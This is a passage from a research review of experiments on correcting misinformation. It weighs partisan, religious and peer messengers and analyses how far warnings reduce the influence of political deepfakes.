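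and the gap between the two partisan correctors, O − I, is the sum of the bonus and the penalty. If I is 2.9 and O is 3.5, the gap is 0.6. With N at 3.5 the whole gap is a bonus, and it is worth the trouble of finding a party colleague to deliver the correction. With N at 2.9 the whole gap is a penalty, and any neutral body would do just as well, provided that the other side stays out of it.

The table shows what the experiments found for each. Gains and penalties are relative to a neutral corrector unless the table gives another comparison.

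| Study | Messenger | Falsehood | Sample | In-group gain | Out-group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berinsky | Republican or Democratic politician | Death panels | 1,596, US | Republican did best with attentive Republicans, not significant | None for Democrats, who also responded most to the Republican |
| Swire and colleagues | "Republicans", "Democrats" or fact-checking website | Trump's statements | 960, US | Only for Republicans who didn't support Trump | None detected |
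| Reinero and colleagues, in Nieman Lab | Politicians, Twitter users, neutral accounts | Political tweets | 1,217, US | Small | Yes: ratings 52% more likely to move the wrong way |
| Carey and colleagues | Republican judges and officials; Bolsonaro's allies | Election fraud | About 3,760, US; 2,949, Brazil | 11 points among US Republicans, compared with a placebo | Not tested |
| Wang and Feldman | Friendly or unfriendly sources, Twitter | False posts on Twitter | US survey | None | Yes, mainly among Democrats |
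| Horvath and colleagues | *Guardian*, *Telegraph*, independent organisation | Migrants and the health service | 1,841, UK | None significant | Leave voters resisted the *Guardian* |
| Lee and colleagues | Liberal or conservative fact-checker | Fake headlines | 216, US | No neutral source; own side and other side did equally well | Same |
| *Separate Effects of Correction Formats and News Source Trustworthiness* | Outlets such as Fox News and CNN | False headlines | Two online samples, US | None | None |
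| Quaranta and Arrigoni | Official source or fact-checking website | Three politicians' statements | 1,984, Italy | Not tested | Not tested |
| Badrinathan and colleagues, in Nordquist | Khan, Modi | Rumours about minorities | Punjab, Pakistan; Uttar Pradesh, India | Khan's tweet lowered support for violence, Modi's did not | Not tested |

The out-group penalty has somewhat better support. It appeared in three of the experiments that included a neutral source for comparison, covering two countries, with politicians, newspapers and Twitter tags as messengers. It doesn't always appear, and when it does, the correction is usually less effective rather than harmful.

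Evidence that corrections work better when they come from one's own side is thinner. It rests on subgroup results in work by Berinsky and by Swire and colleagues, and on a 2018 study by Benegal and Scruggs, as described by Quaranta and Arrigoni. In that study, corrections about climate change worked better on Republicans when they came from Republicans than when they came from scientists. In each case, a Republican was contradicting something that many Republicans wanted to believe or that a leading Republican had said. The advantage may therefore come from speaking against one's own political interest rather than from shared identity.

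A correction from one's own party may persuade because the speaker shares the audience's party or because the speaker is going against that party's interest. These explanations are hard to tell apart among the people most likely to believe a political deepfake, since both apply to a corrector from their own party, so the test has to come from other audiences. If speaking against interest is what counts, a Republican who denies a falsehood about Democrats should convince Democrats too. Berinsky found this among attentive Democrats, and conservatives' response to the liberal fact-checker in the experiment by Lee and colleagues also fits. Swire and colleagues found no such effect among Democrats, but "Republicans" as a group are a much vaguer source than a named senator.

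The people whose corrections would help most have the least reason to make them. Duke identifies this as the real difficulty, since politicians seldom correct falsehoods that benefit their own side. Many of the Republicans Carey and colleagues quoted were judges, who have to rule on the cases before them, whereas a senator who sees a fake video of an opponent can stay silent.

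## Corrections from co-religionists and members of one's own chat group

A preacher or a cousin in the family chat group doesn't face elections, so they may be willing to correct a falsehood that a politician would leave alone. But people in chat groups face social pressure too. Chauchard and Badrinathan (2025), in *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation*, quote an Indian WhatsApp user who forwards messages without being sure they are true, so as not to be the only member who shares nothing. This user also concludes that a message is true if many people in the group like it.

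The experiments on religious messengers and chat-group peers mostly concern written or spoken claims about Covid-19, and none used a deepfake. Two of the four religious experiments involved real clergy, while in the other two the religious element was a verse, a greeting or the name of a group.

### Scripture in a WhatsApp chat

Chauchard and Badrinathan recruited 1,600 Hindu adults in India through an online panel and showed them invented screenshots of a private WhatsApp group in which two members were talking. Each participant saw one of five versions:

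1. **Standard correction.** One member posted a false claim and the other simply said it was incorrect.
2. **Religious message.** The corrector added a verse from the Bhagavad Gita or the Mahabharata, two ancient Hindu texts, with religious images. The verses praised truth or condemned slander.
3. **Religious message in a Hindu group.** The chat's name also showed that it was a Hindu group, and the corrector told members to verify doubtful information before posting it.
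4. **Religious message in a party group.** This was the same, except that the chat's name linked it to the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's ruling Hindu nationalist party.
5. **Placebo.** The members discussed a neutral subject such as wildlife or sport, and nobody posted a falsehood.

Participants wrote a short paragraph about the chat and then judged six headlines, four false and two true. They did this once for conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Covid-19 was a Chinese bioweapon, and once for medical falsehoods, such as the claim that homeopathy cures the disease. The main outcome was the number of headlines they classified correctly. An earlier version of the paper, Badrinathan and Chauchard's *Religious Messaging Against Covid-19 Misinformation*, gives the figures.

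| Version of the chat | Conspiracy theories | Medical falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo (average number correct, out of six) | 2.63 | 2.87 |
| Standard correction | +0.26 | +0.20 (not significant) |
| Religious message | +0.50 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Religious message in a Hindu group | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| Religious message in a BJP group | +0.47 | +0.33 |

Compared with the standard correction, the verse in the religious message added an effect of 0.24 headlines out of six for conspiracy theories, which was barely statistically significant. It added nothing for medical falsehoods (−0.01).

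The estimated effect of adding the Hindu group to the religious message was −0.17 headlines for conspiracy theories and +0.15 for medical falsehoods. Both estimates have margins of error above ±0.2, so the group may have made no difference.

Chauchard and Badrinathan put more weight on the group. They point out that only the corrections from a named group beat the placebo on medical falsehoods, and suggest that people give up long-standing beliefs in traditional remedies only when they see that their own group disapproves of those beliefs. They may be right, but those corrections did not significantly beat the standard one, which fell just short of beating the placebo. The table therefore doesn't show that a Hindu group corrects medical falsehoods better than a stranger does.

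The design also can't isolate the effect of the speakers' identity. Whenever the chat had a Hindu name, the corrector also quoted scripture and urged members to check their facts. To measure the effect of shared religion alone, the researchers would have needed a version in which a member of a Hindu group said only that the claim was wrong. They acknowledge this and say they bundled the elements to get the strongest effect from a limited sample.

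The verse may not have worked through faith either. Chauchard and Badrinathan compare it to a politician contradicting their own party, because people who promote miracle cures in India often appeal to scripture. On that view, devout participants should have responded most, as the researchers predicted, but people responded about equally however religious they were. The verse also helped people judge conspiracy headlines that nobody in the chat had corrected, but the standard correction did not. The verse may have acted as a general reminder to care about the truth, which could explain both results, and a secular reminder might have worked as well.

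The verses worked no better than a plain correction against conspiracy theories about Muslims, India's largest religious minority. This is probably the most important limit for anyone planning to correct deepfakes, because fakes that show a member of another faith committing an outrage are among the most dangerous. The result is also a little surprising, because some of the verses were about slander.

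Some results also did not hold up when the researchers measured how much more accurate people thought the true headlines were than the false ones. By that measure, the standard correction and the religious message in a Hindu group on conspiracy theories no longer had significant effects.

R can't be calculated because the experiment had no group that saw a falsehood without a correction. The researchers did not want to leave a falsehood uncorrected during the pandemic. Corrected people did better than those who had seen neither the falsehood nor the correction, as in the vaccine study by Porter and colleagues, and probably for the same reason. More than three quarters of the sample already believed the bioweapon story. On average, participants classified 6.02 of the 12 headlines correctly, about what they would have got by guessing.

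Chauchard and Badrinathan say they wanted to change what people are willing to endorse in front of others, and that they would count a correction as a success even if people gave the right answer only to look respectable. That standard is reasonable when a rumour could start a riot, but it is less reassuring for the person shown in a deepfake. Viewers who stop repeating a false claim that a mayor took a bribe may still believe it and vote accordingly.

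Hostility caused by falsehoods about another faith can also persist after correction. In *Misinformation, Narratives, and Intergroup Attitudes*, Ursula Daxecker, Hanne Fjelde and Neeraj Prasad tested this in West Bengal after the 2021 state elections. People who read a false claim within a story about a threat from another group became more hostile to that group, and corrections did not meaningfully reduce their hostility, according to PoliSciData's summary, *Misinformation Fuels Out-Group Hostility, Corrections Often Fail*. Thorson studied accusations against politicians and found the same gap between what people believe happened and their attitudes.

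### A greeting at the start of a phone call

Armand, Augsburg and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Religious proximity and misinformation*, that varied a single word in recorded phone messages. They sent the messages to about 4,000 households in the slums of Lucknow and Kanpur, two cities in Uttar Pradesh, India, with a history of tension between Hindus and Muslims. The sample was about 79% Hindu and 21% Muslim.

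A local citizen introduced each message with either "namaste", a Hindu greeting, or "salam alaykum", a Muslim one, and the introductions were otherwise identical. Half the households then heard doctors from well-known local hospitals, and the other half heard gossip about Bollywood stars. The doctors recommended masks, hand-washing and social distancing. They also corrected one false belief in each of the two rounds of calls. One was that a vegetarian diet protects against Covid-19, and the other was that Indians' immune systems do. The same three doctors spoke in all the health messages, and neither their names nor their greetings revealed their religion.

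The researchers chose doctors because the residents trusted them. On a scale from 0 to 1, residents' average trust in information about Covid-19 was 0.85 for information from doctors, 0.73 from the government and 0.53 from religious leaders. In this population, a priest or an imam would have started with less credibility on the subject than a doctor of unknown religion.

Two weeks after each round, interviewers asked people what precautions they were taking and what they believed. They also read out false statements attributed to someone else in the state, such as "if you are vegetarian, you do not need to worry about the coronavirus". The researchers randomly gave this person a Hindu name, a Muslim name or no name, to test whether people agreed more readily with a falsehood when it came from someone of their own faith.

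The researchers' conclusions about shared religion changed as the paper went through several versions.

| Version | Recommended precautions | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| *Countering misinformation with targeted messages* (August 2021) | The doctors' messages improved them | Fell only when the greeting matched the listener's religion, and mainly for beliefs on which Hindus and Muslims differ |
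| *Social Proximity and Misinformation* (2021), revised June 2022 | The doctors' messages improved them, whichever greeting people heard | A matching greeting reduced agreement with falsehoods from people of the listener's own faith by 4.6% |
| *Social Proximity and Misinformation* (December 2023) | The improvement came almost entirely from messages with a matching greeting | Same 4.6% reduction |
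| *Religious proximity and misinformation* (2024) | As in December 2023 | As in December 2023 |

In the 2023 version, the doctors' messages raised an index of precautions by 0.06 standard deviations compared with the gossip. A greeting that matched the recipient's religion raised it by about 0.09 compared with one that didn't. About half of the people sent a doctor's message got each kind of greeting, so these figures imply that the messages had an effect of roughly 0.11 when the religions matched and almost none (0.01) when they didn't.

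That is a striking claim to rest on one word, and the June 2022 version reported no such difference. A change in the statistical model may be part of the reason. The researchers' preregistered plan called for a single model covering both the doctors' messages and the gossip. In the 2023 version they preferred to analyse the doctors' messages alone, and reported that the planned model gave similar but, for some outcomes, less precise results. The effect on precautions may be real, but the evidence for it depends more on the researchers' choices than one would like.

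The effect on falsehoods voiced by people of one's own faith is more certain, because its size is the same in every version since 2022. The doctors' messages without a matching greeting made people less likely to agree with falsehoods from someone of the other faith, but not with those from someone of their own. When the greeting matched, agreement with falsehoods from people of their own faith also fell, by 2.3 points from about 50 on what is effectively a 100-point scale.

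The researchers estimate that the reduction would be 15 points if everyone heard the whole message. Only about 38% of people answered the call, and those who did heard about 40% of the doctors' message, so the average person called heard about 15% of it. Dividing the 2.3-point reduction by 0.15 gives 15 points. This estimate is probably too high, because the greeting was the first word and everyone who answered heard it. If the greeting was what mattered, the 2.3 points should be divided by the 38% who answered, which gives about 6 points.

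The calls were less successful at changing the beliefs that the doctors had directly corrected. Compared with gossip, the doctors' messages did not significantly reduce belief that a vegetarian diet or an Indian immune system protects against the virus. A matching greeting lowered belief in the vegetarian diet by 1.6 points, but this was significant only at the 15% level after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. This weak result is the experiment's closest test of whether a co-religionist can correct a specific falsehood.

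People who answered the phone listened to 13% more of the doctors' message when the greeting matched their religion. A matching greeting didn't change how long they listened to the gossip, so they weren't simply staying on the line to be polite. The shared greeting may have helped because they thought the information was more likely to be meant for them.

Every call opened with a Hindu or a Muslim greeting, so the experiment measured only the gap between in-group and out-group messengers. Without a neutral greeting for comparison, it can't separate an in-group bonus from an out-group penalty. If the penalty explains most of the gap, a campaign could get most of the benefit from a neutral "hello".

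The doctors' messages also had a drawback. About 35% of people who weren't sent them said they frequently checked whether information was true, and the share was 2.3 percentage points lower among people who were. Armand and colleagues suggest that hearing from doctors made people more confident in dismissing falsehoods without checking. That would be a problem if the next falsehood were a convincing video.

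Still, the division of labour in these calls is useful for deepfakes. If a member of the audience's own faith introduces a forensic analyst, the member doesn't have to claim technical expertise and the analyst doesn't have to claim to share the faith.

### Trials with real clergy

The studies with verses and greetings show how a religious cue affects people, but not how people respond to their own imam or priest. Two trials in Pakistan involved religious leaders, but neither tested the correction of a specific falsehood.

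| Study | Who spoke | Religious element | Real clergy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauchard and Badrinathan | Invented WhatsApp users | Hindu scripture, and in some versions a Hindu or BJP group | No |
| Armand and colleagues | A local citizen, then doctors | A Hindu or Muslim greeting | No |
| Avdeenko and colleagues | Charity workers by phone, imams over loudspeakers | The imams' public endorsement | Yes, as messengers |
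| Vyborny | Callers who tried to persuade religious leaders | Religious arguments in some calls | Yes, as the audience |

For *The Power of Faith* (2025), Avdeenko, Gärtner and colleagues worked with a charity, the National Rural Support Programme, in 886 villages in Punjab and Sindh. Between September and November 2020, the charity's staff phoned people in some villages and talked to them about Covid-19 for 15 to 20 minutes. In 147 other villages, the staff made the same calls and local imams also read out a summary over the mosque loudspeakers. A control group got neither. About two months later, the researchers questioned 6,483 people.

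The phone calls alone had no detectable effect on behaviour. In the villages where imams endorsed the campaign, people were 4.2 percentage points less likely than the control group to have worked outside the home in the past week, a fall of 11%. The change came from men, who also reduced their social contacts. Mask use and hand-washing did not change.

The imams seem to have changed what men did without changing what they knew. Men in those villages scored no better on questions about the symptoms and spread of the virus, although they worried more about infecting other people. Women learned more but did not behave differently. The men's result is roughly the reverse of what Swire and colleagues found among Trump's supporters, who changed their beliefs but not their votes. It suggests that religious leaders can influence behaviour by telling people what is right, which is different from convincing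 them that a video is fake.

The loudspeakers also made the message much harder to miss. Imams made 147 announcements in the average village over about three weeks, while people in the phone villages heard the message once. The researchers found no sign that villages with more announcements responded more strongly, and the effect varied with how religious people were. Both findings point to the imams rather than the repetition as the cause. But the researchers did not randomise the number of announcements, and they accept that reminders may have contributed. A group of villages where charity workers made the same announcements over loudspeakers would have shown whether the imams or the repetition mattered.

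Pakistan is also an unusually favourable place for religious messengers. In the surveys that Avdeenko and colleagues cite, 97% of people trust religious institutions, while only 39% have at least some confidence in the World Health Organization. About 94% agree that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. In the Indian slums, residents trusted doctors far more than religious leaders. The right religious messenger depends on the place and the subject, and a campaign that copies the loudspeakers without checking whom people trust could easily fail.

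Clergy also have to agree to speak, and what they say has to be accurate. Avdeenko and colleagues cite research from northern Nigeria, where conspiracy theories spread by religious leaders led to a boycott of polio vaccination. Their own charity needed community activists to persuade the imams to take part.

Innovations for Poverty Action's *Persuading Religious Leaders to Encourage Compliance with COVID-19 Measures in Pakistan* describes a trial by the economist Kate Vyborny, in which callers telephoned 819 religious leaders in Punjab in July 2020, in the weeks before the festival of Eid ul Azha. Some calls made a secular case, explaining how people without symptoms could spread the virus at the mosque and why the leaders mattered in protecting their communities. Others added religious content. The calls made leaders 25% more likely to comply with the government's requirement to tell congregants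 to wear masks at prayers.

The religious content of the calls made no difference. The effect came from leaders who already understood how the virus spreads, so the calls seem to have worked by persuading them to act rather than by teaching them. A short conversation may therefore be enough to get a preacher to speak out about a deepfake. But the trial measured what the leaders did, not whether their congregations believed them.

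### Corrections between members of a chat group

Encrypted services such as WhatsApp can't label false messages, so any correction has to come from someone in the chat. Sumitra Badrinathan and Simon Chauchard tested such corrections with about 5,100 people in India in *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"* (2024). They found that peer corrections substantially reduced belief in falsehoods, including those tied to people's group identities. Party supporters did not systematically resist the corrections.

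They also found that whether anyone objected mattered more than how good the argument was. Citing a source improved a correction in only a minority of cases, and then only slightly. If this applies to videos, a chat group member who has a reason to doubt one may do some good by posting a quick "I don't think that's true", even without a forensic report.

A newer experiment found much smaller effects. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine real Facebook posts about Covid-19, six of them false. Some participants saw a user comment under each of four false posts saying it was wrong. Others saw comments that also linked to a news organisation's fact-check, with its headline and source visible. Participants rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 3.

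| Country | Comment only | Comment with a fact-check link |
|---|---|---|
| India | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| United Kingdom | −0.01 | −0.07 |

Only the Indian result with a link was statistically significant. In the United Kingdom, people barely believed the false posts to begin with, so a correction could not lower belief much.

In both experiments, evidence added little to a peer's correction. Across the three countries, comments with and without a link differed by only 0.05 points, which was not significant. The experiments differed in how much a peer's correction achieved. The setting may explain some of this difference, since a comment from an unknown Facebook user is easier to ignore than an objection in a private chat. Badrinathan worked on both studies, so a difference in the researchers' outlook is unlikely to explain it.

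Altay and colleagues also found that corrections had no effect on posts that nobody had corrected. Likewise, the standard correction in the Hindu chat experiment had no effect on other conspiracy theories. A peer's plain correction seems to work only on the falsehood it addresses, so someone who sees three fake videos of the same politician would probably need a correction for each.

Neither of these findings isolates the effect of belonging to the same group. Kim's (2025) doctoral dissertation in political science, *Correcting Misinformation in Online Groups*, addresses this more directly with four studies from South Korea. Kim found that people in online communities commonly correct one another and favour members of their own community, and that corrections from fellow members reduce false beliefs.

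Members of these communities often know nothing about each other's age, sex, politics or job, so they lack the usual reasons to trust someone who corrects them. According to APARC's *Online Ingroup Bias Helps Correct Misinformation* (2025), a Stanford University seminar announcement, Kim argues that shared membership can take the place of those reasons, and that a correction from a fellow member can be effective even when everyone is anonymous. If so, a regular user of the same fan forum might be able to correct belief in a deepfake without having any special standing.

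Experiments with screenshots don't test how a correction affects the group member who posted the falsehood. Chauchard and Badrinathan point out that their participants watched one user correct another but never received a correction themselves. Someone who has just sent a deepfake to forty relatives has more reason to defend it than a relative reading along, but may also be best placed to tell the others that it was fake.

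## What a fake video does to belief, and what a warning removes

Researchers have tested trusted messengers with written and spoken claims. A deepfake might influence belief more strongly than those claims, and its effect might be harder to undo. The deepfake experiments leave out group identity, and their warnings come from a social media platform or have no stated source.

### Video against text

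Video has no clear advantage over text in making people believe a false story. In autumn 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates. According to a Washington University in St. Louis press release, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the scandal deceived 42% of people who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it.

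The effect on attitudes is less clear. In an earlier draft that Nieman Lab quoted, people who had seen the video rated Warren 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who had seen no fake, and 2.9 points lower than people who had read the text. Those figures imply that the text lowered her rating by about 1.6 points, and the video by nearly three times as much. The researchers treated the 2.9-point gap as no difference because it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the result is also compatible with video having a modestly larger effect. The Next Web (2021) quotes a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that reports the opposite pattern. People believed events more readily on video than in text, but the format made little difference to their attitudes.

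Convincing fakes have also become easy to make. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make deepfakes of Irish politicians with tools he could find online, and tested his invented scandals on 443 people. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of people falsely remembered the event after seeing it as text, 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a higher-quality video that the student made with a paid service. Some of the fakes about Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, made people less willing to vote for him, but those about Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, had no effect on voting intentions. Murphy and colleagues conclude that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text.

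The false memories in Ireland were not hard to remove. The researchers told participants which stories the team had invented, and in a follow-up with 300 people a week later they found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. This was despite false memories being harder to correct than false beliefs, since people who seem to remember a scandal from the news have a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on the video being genuine. But the correctors had made the fake themselves, and few correctors outside a study could be as credible about it.

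Ching and colleagues found only six studies that compared deepfakes with other formats. Two found that people rated deepfakes as more vivid and credible than text, two found no advantage in credibility, and two found no advantage in creating false memories. All six measured how strongly a falsehood influences people (U − B in the formula for residual influence), so they can't show whether a correction removes less of a video's influence than of a text's.

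Party loyalty seems to affect how people judge genuine videos more than how they judge fakes. In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked the same people to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Half of Republicans, but only 20% of Democrats, believed a genuine leaked clip of Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president at a deal after the election. Another genuine clip showed Donald Trump urging Americans to take precautions against Covid-19, and 81% of Republicans believed it, compared with 58% of Democrats. People therefore need little persuading that a video embarrassing their own side is fake, even when it is real, so a corrector from the same party as the person in a deepfake would mostly be telling fellow supporters what they already suspect.

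### The bribe confession

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, that come closest to giving a value of R for a deepfake. The bribe video in the first two lasts a minute. An actor played the official, John Carter, and the researchers replaced his face with another actor's using face-swapping software.

Some viewers first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". A short explanation of the term "deepfake" followed both warnings. The control group watched the muffled recording, in which slot-machine noise hides the confession. Viewers rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

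Experiment 1 compared a control group with people who saw the deepfake after a specific warning. Warned viewers averaged 0.87 for guilt, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and rated Carter 1.3 points less suitable for public office. The deepfake therefore influenced viewers despite the warning, but the experiment can't show how much the warning reduced that influence because nobody watched the deepfake without one.

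Experiment 2 added the missing group, and it also tested what warnings do to the genuine recording with the confession audible.

| Video | Warning | Carter is guilty | The video is a deepfake | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffled (control) | None | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47.1% |
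| Genuine | None | 2.18 | 0.33 | 89.7% |
| Genuine | Generic | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82.1% |
| Genuine | Specific | 1.29 | 0.97 | 65.8% |

With the control group as B, unwarned viewers of the deepfake as U and viewers who read the specific warning as C,

R = (0.62 − (−0.29)) / (2.14 − (−0.29)) = 0.91 / 2.43 ≈ 0.37

The warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect on belief in Carter's guilt and left about 37%. The remaining share is within the 30% to 45% range that the 2017 meta-analysis gives for corrections of mostly written falsehoods. But each group had fewer than 50 people, and a rough calculation from the reported test statistics suggests that the true remaining share could be anywhere from about a tenth to nearly two thirds.

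Experiment 3 tested a different kind of accusation, using a video in which a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, appeared to confess to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. The researchers generated the deepfake with AI trained on a three-minute recording of an actor. Viewers of the deepfake who read a specific warning averaged 1.04 for belief that she had eaten a burger, and unwarned viewers of the genuine version averaged 2.00. There was no control group, so R can't be calculated. If people who had seen no video would have answered "impossible to say", and the deepfake without a warning was as convincing as the genuine video, about half of its influence survived the warning.

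### Viewers who accept that the video is fake

Many people who agreed that the video was a deepfake still relied on what it showed. Among viewers who saw both a warning and the deepfake and then said the video was fake, 54% in Experiment 1 and 45% in Experiment 2 judged Carter guilty because of the video. In Experiment 3, 50% believed because of the video that Palmer had eaten the burger. In the two control groups, 12% and 10% judged Carter guilty because of what they had watched.

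These results limit how much a trusted messenger could add. In Experiment 1, the viewers who accepted that the video was fake averaged 0.87 for guilt, the same as the whole warned group. In Experiment 2, such viewers averaged 0.43, so R = 0.72 / 2.43, or about 0.30. If a messenger had persuaded every viewer that the video was fake, R might therefore have fallen only from 0.37 to about 0.30. This estimate is rough because the viewers who accepted this were a small, self-selected group, and some had read only the generic warning.

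The limit applies to a messenger who says only that the video is fake. A colleague who could say where Carter was that evening, or an investigator who could say who made the video and why, would give viewers another account to believe.

Some of the lingering belief may also be reasonable. The viewers who accepted the warning apparently include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession is probably fake should still be a little more suspicious of the person shown confessing than someone who never heard it.

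A more serious objection is that participants were judging a fictional man in a fictional deepfake, so they could have meant only that Carter took the money in the story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, though nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested confusion. They also argue that people judge fictional characters much as they judge real people, since few cinema viewers would call a character innocent just because the film is fiction. But that comparison seems to support the objection, because viewers call a character guilty without treating the film as evidence, and participants may have done the same with Carter.

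### A fake witness to a car crash

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, avoided one of these problems by testing much larger groups, with 1,250 British participants in each of two experiments. They also changed the task by having participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run, including statements from a witness, the victim's family and a local politician called Christian Whittaker. Most participants then watched a deepfake of a podcast interview in which a woman claimed she had seen Whittaker at the wheel. The control group read only the briefing.

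Half of the viewers first read a warning that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that what it showed was probably untrue. In both experiments this warning lowered belief in Whittaker's guilt, but warned viewers still thought he was guiltier than the control group did.

The researchers also tested whether the warning would work better if the woman seemed less credible. In their first experiment they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research suggested that British listeners would trust a foreign accent less. Instead, viewers thought the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be a deepfake, and they thought Whittaker guiltier after watching it. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people notice flaws in an artificial voice more easily when the accent is familiar. If so, a fake of someone from the viewer's own community might be slightly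 easier to spot, although their evidence for this is tentative. The warning worked about equally well with either accent.

The second experiment used only the British-accented video and added a spoken introduction, which told some viewers that the witness was a doctor and respected member of the community and others that she was a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Spearing and colleagues report that the warning and the damaging introduction together removed about half of the deepfake's effect, compared with the version with the respected doctor and no warning. Their test statistics can also be used to estimate the effect of each separately.

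| Witness | Effect remaining without a warning | Effect remaining with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Respected doctor | 100% (the starting point) | About 70% |
| Socialite with fraud convictions | About 60% | About 50% |

By this estimate, the warning removed about 30% of the effect when the witness was a respected doctor. When she was a socialite with convictions, the effect was smaller and the warning removed only about a fifth of it. Discrediting her therefore weakened the accusation without strengthening the warning. It also didn't change how many people thought the video was a deepfake.

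An R of about 0.7 is much worse than the 0.37 in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribe experiment. The warning about the podcast called its content only "likely" to be false, which may have left more doubt about whether it was false. Spearing and colleagues also point out that the accusation explains who drove the car, so removing it leaves a gap in viewers' mental model of the event. The paint and gas played the same role in the warehouse fire story.

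None of this shows whether a trusted messenger would help, because Spearing and colleagues varied the credibility of the woman in the fake, not of whoever issued the warning. The warning didn't say who had flagged the video. The researchers also acknowledge an ethical problem with discrediting the person in a deepfake, since that person may be real and may never have said any of it.

### What viewers say convinced them

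Clark and Lewandowsky asked people to explain in their own words why they thought the video was or was not a deepfake. Among the warned viewers who judged it fake, more cited something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, than cited the warning, and some cited both.

| Experiment | Warned viewers who judged the video fake | Cited something in the video | Cited the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
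| 1 (bribe) | 52 | 62% | 42% |
| 2 (bribe) | 28 | 71% | 43% |
| 3 (burger) | 30 | 80% | 20% |

Clark and Lewandowsky think this suggests a lack of trust in warnings, or at least in this one. If they are right, a messenger whom viewers trust more could be more effective.

But people's stated reasons may not reflect what changed their minds. In Experiment 2, unwarned viewers rated the deepfake 0.27 for being fake and the genuine video 0.33, so on average they could not tell them apart. With the specific warning, the deepfake's rating rose to 1.88. The defects were visible without the warning, but most people seem to have counted them as evidence only once it gave them a reason to look, so the warning and the defects probably worked together.

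The genuine recording gives some idea of how a warning might work on a flawless fake. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely flagged it as a deepfake, its fakeness rating rose by only 0.64 points, compared with 1.61 for the actual deepfake. Carter's guilt rating fell to 1.29, so R was (1.29 + 0.29) / (2.18 + 0.29), or about 0.64. In Experiment 3, flagging the genuine video of Palmer did not detectably increase belief that it was fake. The difference in how well the warning worked on genuine and fake videos was not statistically significant in Experiment 2, and just missed significance for fakeness ratings in Experiment 3. Still, the pattern suggests that a plain warning could leave nearly two thirds of a flawless fake's influence in place, instead of a little over a third.

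### Fakes without visible defects

Visible flaws make viewers more sceptical. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) made deepfake versions of a recorded lesson about viruses, with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. They found that the flaws made the lesson less credible to viewers, though its content was accurate. They collected their data in 2023, when such flaws were more common.

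In the latest studies, how well people spot fakes depends on which fakes they see. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 young adults short clips of public figures speaking, including deepfakes collected from sources such as YouTube. Participants identified 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the genuine videos. Those who relied on the speaker's appearance, such as irregularities in the face, identified 84% of the deepfakes.

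People do worse with clips from newer generators. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 Americans in November 2025 on silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them recorded and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers recognised as fake only 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had generated from a written description, though the test included just six such clips.

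People can also mistake genuine footage for fake. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a test in which 20 reviewers judged real and generated videos of crises. They labelled real videos as generated 22.8% of the time. They correctly identified 52.9% of videos from closed commercial generators and 68.6% of those from open-source ones.

These error rates mean that a viewer's own verdict is weak evidence. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, apply Bayes' theorem to the problem. If p is the share of videos that are fake, d the share of fakes that a viewer calls fake, and f the share of genuine videos that the viewer calls fake, then

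share of "fake" verdicts that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Reviewers of crisis videos called 60.3% of the generated videos and 22.8% of the genuine ones fake. If one video in ten is fake, only about 23% of the videos that a viewer with these rates calls fake would be fake (0.0603 / (0.0603 + 0.2052)), and the rest would be genuine.

Lewis and colleagues also tested whether a warning helps people spot a deepfake themselves. They showed British participants four genuine clips of Tom Cruise and one high-quality deepfake of him. Without a warning, 32.9% noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of people who had watched only genuine clips. When the researchers warned another group that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake, only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else. The researchers conclude that successful warnings may have to rely on viewers'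 trust in whoever checked the video, and that viewers may dismiss a warning they think is politically motivated.

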